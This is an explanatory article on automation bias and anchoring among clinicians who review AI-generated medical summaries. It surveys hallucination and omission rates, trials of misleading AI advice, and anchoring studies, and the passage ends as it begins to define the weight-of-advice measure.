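# Automation bias and anchoring when clinicians review AI-generated summaries

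## What AI summaries are and what their reviewers are asked to do

In medicine, an AI summary is a text that a language model (software such as OpenAI's GPT-4) writes from a patient's record or a recorded visit for a clinician to read, edit or sign. Hospitals want these summaries because many records are now too long to read. One in five admitted patients arrives with an electronic record about as long as *Moby Dick*, according to *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* that notes grew 60% longer within a decade.

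Hospitals and clinics use AI summary tools expecting a clinician to check the text before anyone relies on it. Automation bias and anchoring could weaken that check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output in place of one's own checking and judgment. Anchoring is the tendency for information seen first to influence a later judgment, whether or not that information is right. How much either could affect the review depends on what the clinician is checking and what they compare it with.

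### Four products

A chart summary condenses existing notes for a clinician who is about to see the patient. Nobody signs it, and the reader decides whether to compare it with the notes. At UC San Diego Health, Kahl and colleagues tested a tool from the record-software company Epic Systems that briefly summarizes notes a physician picks from a list.

A discharge summary goes to whoever looks after the patient next. Its core is the hospital course, the narrative of what happened during the stay. Writing the whole document can take a physician from 15 minutes to more than an hour, which is a large part of why an AI-generated draft is appealing.

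For visit notes, software records the conversation and a model turns it into the note that the clinician would otherwise type. Mount Sinai Medical Center (2026), a hospital in Miami Beach, announced that it was extending Epic's version of this software from physicians to its ward nurses, and promised that nothing enters a patient's record until a clinician has reviewed and approved it.

The remaining product is the drafted reply to a patient's online portal message. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026), which argues for outside evaluation of these tools, puts Epic's output at about a million drafts a month across more than 150 health systems. These replies often do more than summarize. For example, a draft that tells a patient to stop taking a tablet contains AI advice, meaning a diagnosis, estimate or recommendation from an AI system. Findings about AI advice do not automatically apply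 to summaries of a record.

### From the record to the signature

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Epic's hospital-course tool at the University Medical Centre in Groningen. The record software first collects the patient's demographic details, principal problem, problem list, coded events, and certain types of clinical note in date order. It does not include laboratory results, vital signs or scan findings separately, so a potassium value that no doctor mentioned in a note never reaches the model. The software then adds a prompt, which contains standing instructions on what to include and what to leave out. Epic wrote the prompt, keeps its exact text proprietary and uses the same one for every specialty. GPT-4o then generates the hospital course in Dutch.

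In routine use, an AI summary appears in the record as an editable draft, which the hospital requires the clinician to review and edit. The clinician then signs it, and the next doctor receives it as a colleague's document. The only human check therefore comes between draft and signature, after the software has selected which parts of the record to use as input.

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, asked physicians for a text that was complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulation (invented content). A physician can judge concision and cohesion from the draft alone, but finding confabulation means checking each statement in the draft against the record. To judge completeness, the physician has to read through the record, which the tool was supposed to spare them, and check that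 the draft includes every relevant fact.

### Kinds of error

A hallucination is content in an AI summary that its source does not support, and it can be plausible. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 summarised simulated general-practice records, and in one case it described a decision to increase diabetes medication because control was worsening. The dose had gone up, but the recorded reason was that the patient had tolerated the starting dose. The practice had not yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control was worsening. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, a paper from Taiwan, reports that the model sometimes generated an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. Although nurses had to confirm every note, the researchers judged the remaining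 risk unacceptable and stopped using the model for vital signs.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) sorted 191 hallucinated sentences by type. Fabrications accounted for 43%. Another 30% were negations, in which the note contradicted a clinically relevant fact, and the rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had stated.

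An omitted fact is a clinically relevant fact in the source that the summary leaves out. One physician in the San Diego test pointed to a patient who was being worked up for a kidney transplant. The work-up was recorded in one of the notes the model had summarised but was missing from the summary. A false statement can also conceal an omission. The co-founder of a clinical AI firm told MDedge that some summaries contained the line "no known drug allergies" for patients who had drug allergies.

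Some errors change the severity or certainty of a finding. Aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, is graded by severity, and the grade helps determine whether the patient needs a new valve. A San Diego physician reported that a summary had "moderate" where the cardiology note had "severe". Kahl and colleagues describe the reverse in their discussion, but the physician's comment, which they quote, is probably more reliable because the physician compared the two texts. Understating the severity could delay treatment, and overstating it could prompt treatment the patient does not need. A change in certainty, such as "possible pneumonia" becoming "pneumonia", can be just as easy to miss.

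Models can also misread abbreviations. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation in African primary care, gives the clearest example, though it involves AI advice rather than a summary. A clinician had written "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model expanded it to "female genital circumcision". A doctor who knew the local shorthand would see the mistake at once, but a doctor elsewhere who read only the expanded version might not.

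Checking a summary against the record will not catch an error that was already there, because a summary that repeats the error is faithful to its source. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Healthcare AI repeats lies* that researchers at New York's Mount Sinai Health System inserted a single fake recommendation into real discharge summaries and gave them to language models, several of which treated it as genuine.

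### How often the tools get it wrong

Published error rates range from about 1% to almost 50%, mostly because researchers counted different things. Asgari and colleagues had doctors review visit notes sentence by sentence. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted summaries with at least one error. Kahl and colleagues collected users' comments. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results of a 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, which evaluated Epic's inpatient summary tool across Mount Sinai's seven hospitals in New York.

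| Evaluation | Text under test | Who looked for errors | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 notes from mock consultations | Two doctors per note, with a senior clinician settling disagreements | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences hallucinated; 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences omitted |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits | Reviewers with the original note | Of 100 summaries, 42% had hallucinations, 47% had omissions, 33% had no error |
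| Kahl and colleagues | GPT-4 chart summaries | Ten physicians, commenting freely | In 147 sets of comments, 5 reports of hallucination and 46 of missing information |
| Bodanki and colleagues, via Yesil Science | Summaries from Epic's IP Insights | An automated detector | 11.79% of 40,452 separate statements flagged as hallucinated |

The tools in the top two rows may be more alike than their error rates suggest, because one rate is per sentence and the other is per document. Asgari's 12,999 sentences came from 450 notes, about 29 sentences each, and 191 of them were hallucinated, or 0.42 per note. If no note had contained more than one, 42% of the notes would have contained a hallucination, the same figure as for the emergency summaries. Some notes surely had several, so the true share was lower, but a rate of 1.47% per sentence is compatible with a large minority of documents needing correction.

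The two percentages from Asgari and colleagues are not comparable with each other either, although people often compare them. The hallucination rate is a percentage of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a percentage of the sentences in the conversations, which had nearly four times as many. There were 1,712 omissions and 191 hallucinations, a ratio of about nine to one, whereas the ratio between the percentages is a little over two to one. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%), meaning that they could change diagnosis or management if nobody corrected them. But there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

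That study's totals pool 18 experiments, and a single configuration that the team rejected accounts for 54 of the 191 hallucinations, so the average overstates how often a finished product would hallucinate. The best configurations produced one or two major hallucinations in 25 notes. But the team arrived at those by revising prompts and retesting them on the same small set of consultations, which tends to make the final version look better than it is. Every author also worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts.

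The San Diego numbers are counts of what physicians reported, not error rates. A hallucination was counted only if a physician noticed it and wrote it down, and whether physicians notice hallucinations is in doubt, so five reports in 147 is a minimum. Kahl and colleagues observe that missing information is harder to detect than invented information, so the 46 reports of omissions probably fall further short of the real number. The tool's age was also part of the problem. It ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at a time, sometimes enough for just two notes.

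Researchers at Mount Sinai broke each summary into single factual claims, a unit smaller than a sentence. Each summary had about 60 claims, and a detector flagged about 12% of them, or roughly seven per summary. Yesil Science calls these claims fabricated, which is too strong. The detector had agreed with physicians on 96.95% of claims, but the validation set contained only five summaries. Disagreement on about 3% of claims is large relative to a 12% rate, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. Two other results do not depend on the detector. The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes, and when it summarized the same case again, the two versions matched in meaning only 37.9% of the time, so what a clinician learns about a patient may depend on which version they see.

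*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review, did not pool the rates it found, citing differences in definitions, models and outcome measures.

### The case for the tools

The fair comparison for AI summaries is with physicians' own, which are often incomplete and written in a hurry. In an early Stanford result from 2024, physicians more often than not preferred summaries from adapted language models to those written by human experts, according to Stanford HAI's *AI can outperform humans writing medical summaries*.

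In later comparisons, raters who were not told who had written each summary scored AI and clinicians about equally. In Groningen, the AI and physician versions of 292 discharge summaries had the same median total score. The AI versions were more concise but less complete, and both reviewers were willing to trust 85.3% of them, against 95.5% of the physicians'. Shemtob's raters scored GPT-4 at 7.00 out of 10 and clinicians at 7.39, and judged GPT-4 less likely to omit something important. However, they guessed the author correctly about 90% of the time, so the blinding was weak. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared the one-sentence openings of emergency physicians' notes with versions written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's version scored higher for accuracy, 4.18 against 3.40 out of 5, and raters preferred it in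 50 of 99 cases and the physician's in 38. But the raters had only the old notes that the model had received, while the physician had also met the patient, so the raters could have mistaken a true detail from the bedside for an error.

The most recent results are the most favourable. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study at five London hospital sites in which GPT-4o mini drafted summaries for about half of 1,294 real stays, and a clinician had to review and edit each draft before sign-off. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, assessors were 22.2 percentage points more likely to accept the AI drafts with few or no edits than the doctors' summaries. Missing or incorrect data scored 3 or more for potential harm in 26.2% of the AI drafts and 45.1% of the doctors' summaries. At Stony Brook University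 in New York State, reviewers preferred summaries by GPT-5.2, a much newer model, in 95% of 60 long and complicated cases. Spangler (2026), in *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better*, reported that they found fewer relevant omissions in the AI summaries than in the physicians' and no significant difference in potential harm.

Together, these comparisons make a good case for letting a model write the first draft, and the case has strengthened as models have improved. They provide much less evidence about how well clinicians check those drafts in practice, because the assessors were grading finished texts for a study, with instructions to look for faults and no patients waiting. That check still matters even when a draft is better than the average doctor's, since roughly a quarter of the London drafts scored 3 or more for potential harm.

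How well a draft reads is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians compared AI-generated and physician-written narratives for 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, without knowing which were which. They liked the two kinds equally and rated their quality similarly, but the AI narratives averaged 2.91 errors each and the physician-written ones 1.82. Most of the errors were minor, though the AI narratives also scored somewhat higher for overall potential harm. The AI narratives were more concise and coherent, which may be why the physicians liked them just as much despite the extra errors.

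### Reviewers who know the patient and reviewers who do not

Clinicians come to these texts from two different positions. Some already know the patient and have formed a view. A doctor who has just finished a consultation can compare the drafted note with memory, and so can a ward physician who has looked after someone all week. Their memory is incomplete, but it is independent of the draft, so they may notice an error or omission without opening the record. The risk is that they defer to the draft when it contradicts something they had right.

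Other reviewers first learn about the patient from the summary. Emergency physicians generally see people they have never treated, as Golchini and colleagues point out, and the opening one-line summary can shape their first diagnostic reasoning. The same is true of a ward team receiving a patient from the emergency department, the setting of *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff*, by Genes, Simon and colleagues. It is also true of a locum reading a chart summary two minutes before an appointment. These clinicians have no earlier opinion for the summary to contradict, so a plausible error does not surprise them and they have no sign that a fact has been omitted. Their only protection is to check the source, which they must decide to do without any particular reason for suspicion.

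For the San Diego valve patient, the cardiologist who had graded the stenosis as severe would notice that the summary called it "moderate". An emergency doctor with only the summary would see an ordinary sentence about a common condition and might base the night's treatment on it.

The same document can be read by people in both positions. The physician who signs a discharge summary usually knows the patient, while the general practitioner who opens it the following week may know nothing about the admission except what the summary contains. Anything the physician misses reaches the general practitioner under a colleague's signature, and the general practitioner has much less chance of catching it.

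## What automation bias is and what trials of wrong AI advice show

Automation bias, which psychologists first described in pilots, is one reason a physician might sign a discharge summary with an error in it. The physician may instead have been in a hurry, or may not have known enough medicine to see the mistake, so the error alone does not establish automation bias.

### A term from the cockpit

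In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots work with cockpit computers. Mosier's group defined automation bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software). A pilot with this bias accepts the computer's answer as a mental shortcut and stops looking at the other instruments.

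Automation bias can lead to commission errors, in which the user acts on wrong automated output, and omission errors, in which the user fails to notice or act on something because the automated output did not mention it. Early experiments differed on which is more common. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis at City University London, cites two studies by Skitka's group in which commission errors were more frequent, and an aviation study by Mosier's group with a 55% omission rate and no commission errors. In a flight simulation that *Check the box!* describes, two-person crews were as prone to the bias as single pilots.

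The effort of checking seems to matter a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. Checking an AI summary against the record takes similar extra work.

### How the errors would look in one summary

Suppose a general practitioner is about to see a 78-year-old woman with a urinary infection and reads an AI summary of her chart. The summary lists warfarin, a blood thinner, among her current medicines. Her notes mention warfarin only in a letter saying the hospital stopped it after a bleed. The summary also leaves out a recent blood test that showed poor kidney function.

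If the doctor renews the warfarin because of the hallucination, that is a commission error. If the summary does not mention her kidneys and the doctor therefore prescribes nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic to avoid when the kidneys work poorly, that is an omission error. The term "omission error" refers to the doctor's mistake, not to the missing fact in the summary.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review used "complacency" for the tendency to rely on automated advice and "bias" for adopting that advice without independent verification, and traced both to how people allocate attention. A doctor who no longer opens the notes after reading two hundred good summaries is complacent even when the next summary is right. Goddard regards commission errors as the clearer sign of automation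 bias, because an omission error may just be a lapse of attention.

Clinicians can also open the notes without properly checking the summary against them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people follow wrong output even after accessing enough information to know that it is wrong. So a log showing that the doctor opened the hospital letter would not prove that the doctor compared it with the summary.

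Some reliance on a summary is reasonable, but it becomes a bias when it exceeds what the tool's track record and the stakes justify. For example, a doctor who knows that the tool rarely gets medicines wrong might check only the high-risk ones and trust the rest. The doctor will occasionally miss an error, but this may still be a good use of limited time.

A doctor can also write the same prescription out of ignorance. One who reads the kidney result but does not know that it makes nitrofurantoin unsuitable will prescribe the drug with or without the summary. We can therefore attribute the error to the summary only if we know what the doctor would have done without it, and much of the evidence on automation bias is weak on this point.

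### The older medical evidence

The two numbers that writers on patient safety quote most often come from a systematic review, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), and Goddard's thesis, which sets out the calculations. Clinicians gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 6 to 11% of cases, and wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Both numbers come from studies of software that predates language models.

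The 6 to 11% range comes from four studies of harmful reversals, which the older papers call negative consultations. The rate was 6% in Friedman's 1999 study, 7% in Westbrook's, 8% (21 of 272) in Berner's and 11% in McKibbon's. These are percentages of all cases, including those in which the clinician was wrong from the start. In Westbrook's study, only 29% of answers were correct beforehand, so a 7% loss means that about a quarter of the correct answers became wrong. The overall share of correct answers still rose to 50%.

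McKibbon's physicians, who had the highest rate, looked up answers in electronic resources they had chosen themselves, which is not following automated advice in the usual sense. None of the four studies had a control group for the reversals, and some people change a right answer to a wrong one simply because they reconsider it.

The 26% figure is better evidence because it comes from comparisons with clinicians who had no computer advice. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) credits it to a 2014 publication, but Goddard calculated it in the 2012 thesis by pooling four small studies. In three of them, doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for medication errors in computer-generated or handwritten orders, which is a rather different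 task.

With the wrong computer output, 231 of 427 decisions (54%) were wrong in the way the output suggested, compared with 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). The 26% is a relative increase, and the absolute increase was about 12 percentage points. These errors were common even among people who never saw the wrong output, occurring at more than three-quarters of the rate seen with it.

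Errors of this kind also happen in ordinary care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients then received unnecessary heart rhythm drugs or blood thinners.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten mammograms but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

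| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The radiologists did not read the test cases unaided, so the 60-point gap among the inexperienced combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Radiologists working alone would very likely get more than one mammogram in five right, so the wrong suggestions almost certainly made them much less accurate, though the size of the effect is unknown.

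In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. But a lower error rate might not make each error safer. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that highly accurate systems make users less able to notice the occasional failure.

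Sánchez also reviews a small experiment on omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. An unmarked cancer on a mammogram is probably the closest parallel in this literature to a fact omitted from an AI summary, although the mammogram reader still has the whole image in view.

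### Qazi's trial of AI-trained physicians

Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice from a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, April 2026). The 44 physicians they recruited from several institutions in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

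Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations and their usual reference sources whenever they wanted. The 22 physicians in the control group saw unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a trained doctor should be able to recognise these errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

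Three physicians scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The control group averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of control cases and 76.1% of cases in the group with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

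Those averages understate the effect of the planted errors. The groups received different advice on only three of the six cases, so if they did equally well on the other three, a 14-point difference overall means a difference of about 28 points on the cases with planted errors. Some of the physicians never looked at the advice, which suggests the effect was even larger among those who did.

Every participant had taken the course, so, as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained comparison group. It therefore doesn't show whether training in AI helps. The same research group has since tested warnings as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

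### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same

Adam Rodman, Taro Shimizu and Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, object to calling this result automation bias. They think the trial shows that wrong information makes people reason worse, and that a wrong diagnosis from a colleague would have the same effect.

The design of Qazi's trial cannot answer them. Its protocol measures automation bias as the difference in scores between the groups, but the control group had correct AI advice, which may have raised its scores. Suppose that physicians would score 70% alone and 85% with correct advice. A physician who spotted and ignored all three planted errors would not have been misled, but would still score 85% on three cases and 70% on the other three, or 77.5% overall. That is 7.5 points below the control group, more than half of the reported difference.

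Nobody knows how much correct advice helped in Lahore. In an earlier randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. If the gain was as small in Lahore, the loss of good advice would explain little of the difference, and most of it would be real harm. But Qazi's participants had been trained to use a language model, and the gains from one may depend on such training.

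The trial also did not record what the physicians thought before they saw the advice. It therefore cannot distinguish physicians who had no diagnosis in mind and adopted the AI's wrong one from those who abandoned a correct diagnosis. The results also cannot be used to calculate measures that require an initial answer, such as relative self-reliance.

Two more control groups would largely settle the dispute. One would receive no advice, to show whether physicians do worse with wrong advice than they do alone. The other would read the same wrong text under a colleague's name. The wrong advice should do equal harm under either label if Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, but more harm under the AI label if people defer to machines in particular.

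### Experiments that changed the source

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) made most of the second comparison in *Do as AI say*. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and showed each participant eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, which was wrong for two of the eight cases. The study presented the advice as coming from an AI system in half of the design and from an experienced radiologist in the other half.

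Under both labels, physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy was about 40% higher with correct advice than with wrong advice among the radiologists, and about 38% higher among the other physicians. The label made no significant difference to accuracy. The radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they still followed it.

Susceptibility to wrong advice varied widely between individuals. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and another 28% rejected all the wrong advice they received. Among the other physicians, the figures were 42% and 17%. Nothing the researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible.

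This is the best evidence for Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's position, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label, since the effect came fairly close to significance among the non-radiologists (p = 0.08). Gaube and colleagues also had no group without advice. Humans wrote the advice, so the experiment tested what physicians do when they believe a machine is advising them. It did not test the fluent, assured prose of a language model, which Sánchez suggests could convey more confidence than the content deserves.

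The labeled source of the advice does sometimes matter. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used the same materials but gave only correct advice, found that physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) notes that some research outside medicine finds that people follow machines more readily than humans, while other research finds that they punish machines more harshly than humans for the same mistakes.

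*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) provides less direct support for the objection. In its first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients, whom a supposed AI had classified as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The classification was false, since in both groups 70% of treated patients recovered, against 20% of untreated ones. The doctors saw each result immediately, but they went on trusting the classification and struggled to learn from the results. Members of the public had behaved in much the same way in the team's earlier study, where the classification was not presented as the work of an AI.

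### Experiments with a no-advice group

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compares consultations with and without AI advice, which Qazi's trial did not do. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed its suggested diagnoses on the screen. In the other 120, the assistant ran but was hidden from the doctors, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached the AI's wrong diagnosis on their own. The assistant produced its errors itself, whereas Qazi's team wrote the errors used in their trial. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

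Two Dutch experiments tested wrong diagnostic suggestions without involving AI. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (2012), van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues asked 38 hospital residents to agree or disagree with a diagnosis printed above each of eight cases. In a pilot, 15 similar participants had diagnosed the same cases without suggestions. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (2022), Staal, Speelman and colleagues gave medical interns referral letters with a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none.

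| Study | Source of the wrong output | Measure | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goddard, four pooled studies | Computer ECG readings or computer-generated orders | Decisions with the matching error | 42% | 54% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Assistant built on GPT-4o | First diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one | 40.4% | 56.9% |
| van den Berge and colleagues | Printed suggestion, no AI | Correct judgments | 82% | 59% |
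| Staal and colleagues | General practitioner's letter | Mean accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The top two rows show similar results, despite the decades of software development between them. In both, roughly 40% of clinicians' decisions contained the computer's error when they had not seen it, and about 55% did when they had. Counting every agreement with a wrong AI as automation bias will therefore overstate the bias several times over, because doctors and software find some of the same cases hard. The Spanish result is also uncertain on its own, with an adjusted difference of 17 points and a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8. Over all the cases, the assistant made doctors more likely to include the correct diagnosis among their three best guesses (74.6% against 62.3%).

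The Dutch experiments had different results. Van den Berge's residents did much worse with a wrong suggestion than the pilot group had done with none, although the pilot group had to name a diagnosis and the residents had to judge a printed one. (Residents accepted 52% of the wrong suggestions according to the paper's discussion, but about 41% judging by its reported scores.) Seeing four correct suggestions first did not make them more trusting. Staal's interns were no less accurate with a wrong suggestion, though they considered fewer alternative diagnoses. This counts against the claim that a colleague's error would do the same harm, but the analysis covered only 39 interns, and the cases were so hard that they got about half of them wrong in any condition.

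Studies that record a first answer tend to find smaller effects than the mammography experiment did. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of radiography, accuracy fell by 4.8 points after wrong AI feedback and rose by 13.4 after correct feedback. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. The setting may also inflate some results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did a task from their own work. Five of the nine studies that found automation bias used paid online workers with little reason to check anything.

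On present evidence, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right that a colleague's error would also have caused much of the harm in Qazi's trial. None of these experiments compares no advice, wrong human advice and wrong AI advice while also recording the clinician's first view, so it remains possible that clinicians defer more to AI than to colleagues. Either way, a hospital that relies on clinicians to catch errors has a problem. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy, because teaching doctors about AI's weaknesses will do little for those who would believe any plausible note.

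All of these experiments tested advice or classifications, and in most of them the clinician could find the evidence against the wrong answer in the ECG, X-ray or written case in front of them. A clinician reading an AI summary may have to search hundreds of notes for that evidence, so wrong statements could be harder to reject than these trials suggest.

An AI draft can also appear before the physician has formed a view of the case. By contrast, Gaube and colleagues observe that physicians typically ask a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, and can then question the answer.

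## How seeing the AI's version first affects judgment

A physician who reads an AI draft before forming a view can be influenced by it through anchoring, without ever deciding to trust it.

### Where the idea comes from

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people given 10 and 45% among those given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust, but stop too soon.

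People can also anchor on a starting point of their own. High-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same product written in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. A physician's first impression of a patient can work in much the same way, so a physician who hasn't seen the AI's version can still be anchored.

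The volunteers had no reason to think that the wheel's number was related to the United Nations, so they were not deferring to it as people do in automation bias. An anchored physician may check a good deal, think hard and reach a conclusion that feels independent but is still closer to the AI's than it would otherwise have been. Anchoring and automation bias are not sharply distinct, and Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, treat anchoring on machine advice as one aspect of automation bias. Anchors can also help. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* gives the example of an accurate base rate, which is a sound starting point for a clinician.

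Dan Ly and colleagues found what looks like anchoring in ordinary emergency care. According to UCLA Health, they studied 108,000 Veterans Affairs patients with heart failure who came to emergency departments short of breath between 2011 and 2018. Triage staff entered a reason for each visit before the physician saw the patient. When that reason mentioned heart failure, physicians were about a third less likely to test for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs that also causes breathlessness. *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making* (2023), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, adds that testing could also be slower.

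Both groups had the same rate of pulmonary embolism within 30 days. This is evidence against the explanation that triage staff mentioned heart failure when the patient looked like a typical case of it, which would make less testing reasonable. It doesn't rule out that explanation, because a clot that nobody looks for may never be recorded.

### A summary can mislead without a false statement

The visit reasons in Ly's study were true, since every patient had heart failure. A reviewer who compared them with the record would have found nothing to correct.

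Suppose a 70-year-old man with heart failure arrives breathless three weeks after a knee replacement. One AI summary opens with his heart failure and his two admissions this year for fluid overload, and mentions the knee replacement further down, under past surgery. Another contains the same facts but opens with the knee replacement. A doctor who reads the second summary will probably think of a clot early, because surgery makes clots more likely. The first makes his breathlessness look like a third episode of fluid overload. If the summary leaves out the operation, the doctor may never think of a clot.

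Order and emphasis matter most when there is very little space. The one-sentence openings that Golchini and colleagues tested have room for only two or three facts. Choosing what to include is also a known weakness of the tools in use, and physicians reported omissions to Kahl and colleagues.

Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that language models change emphasis in systematic ways. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four older models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, summarize news interviews and product reviews. Another model labeled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 21.86% of cases, usually to or from neutral. Changes between positive and negative made up no more than about 4% for any model. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the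 first third of the source than to the middle third.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) tested 27 summarization models on news. The models' summaries often contained more framing (selective emphasis and omission) than summaries written by people, and the rates were higher for stories about science and public health.

When a model summarizes several documents at once, their order can also affect the summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles were closer in meaning to whichever article the model read first. In a hospital, the record software sets the order. The Epic tool in the Groningen evaluation supplies notes by date, so if its model has the same tendency, its summaries would be closer in meaning to the notes from admission, when the diagnosis is usually least certain. This is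 a guess about clinical tools, but a hospital could easily test it by reversing the order of the notes.

### Measuring the pull

When the judgment is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

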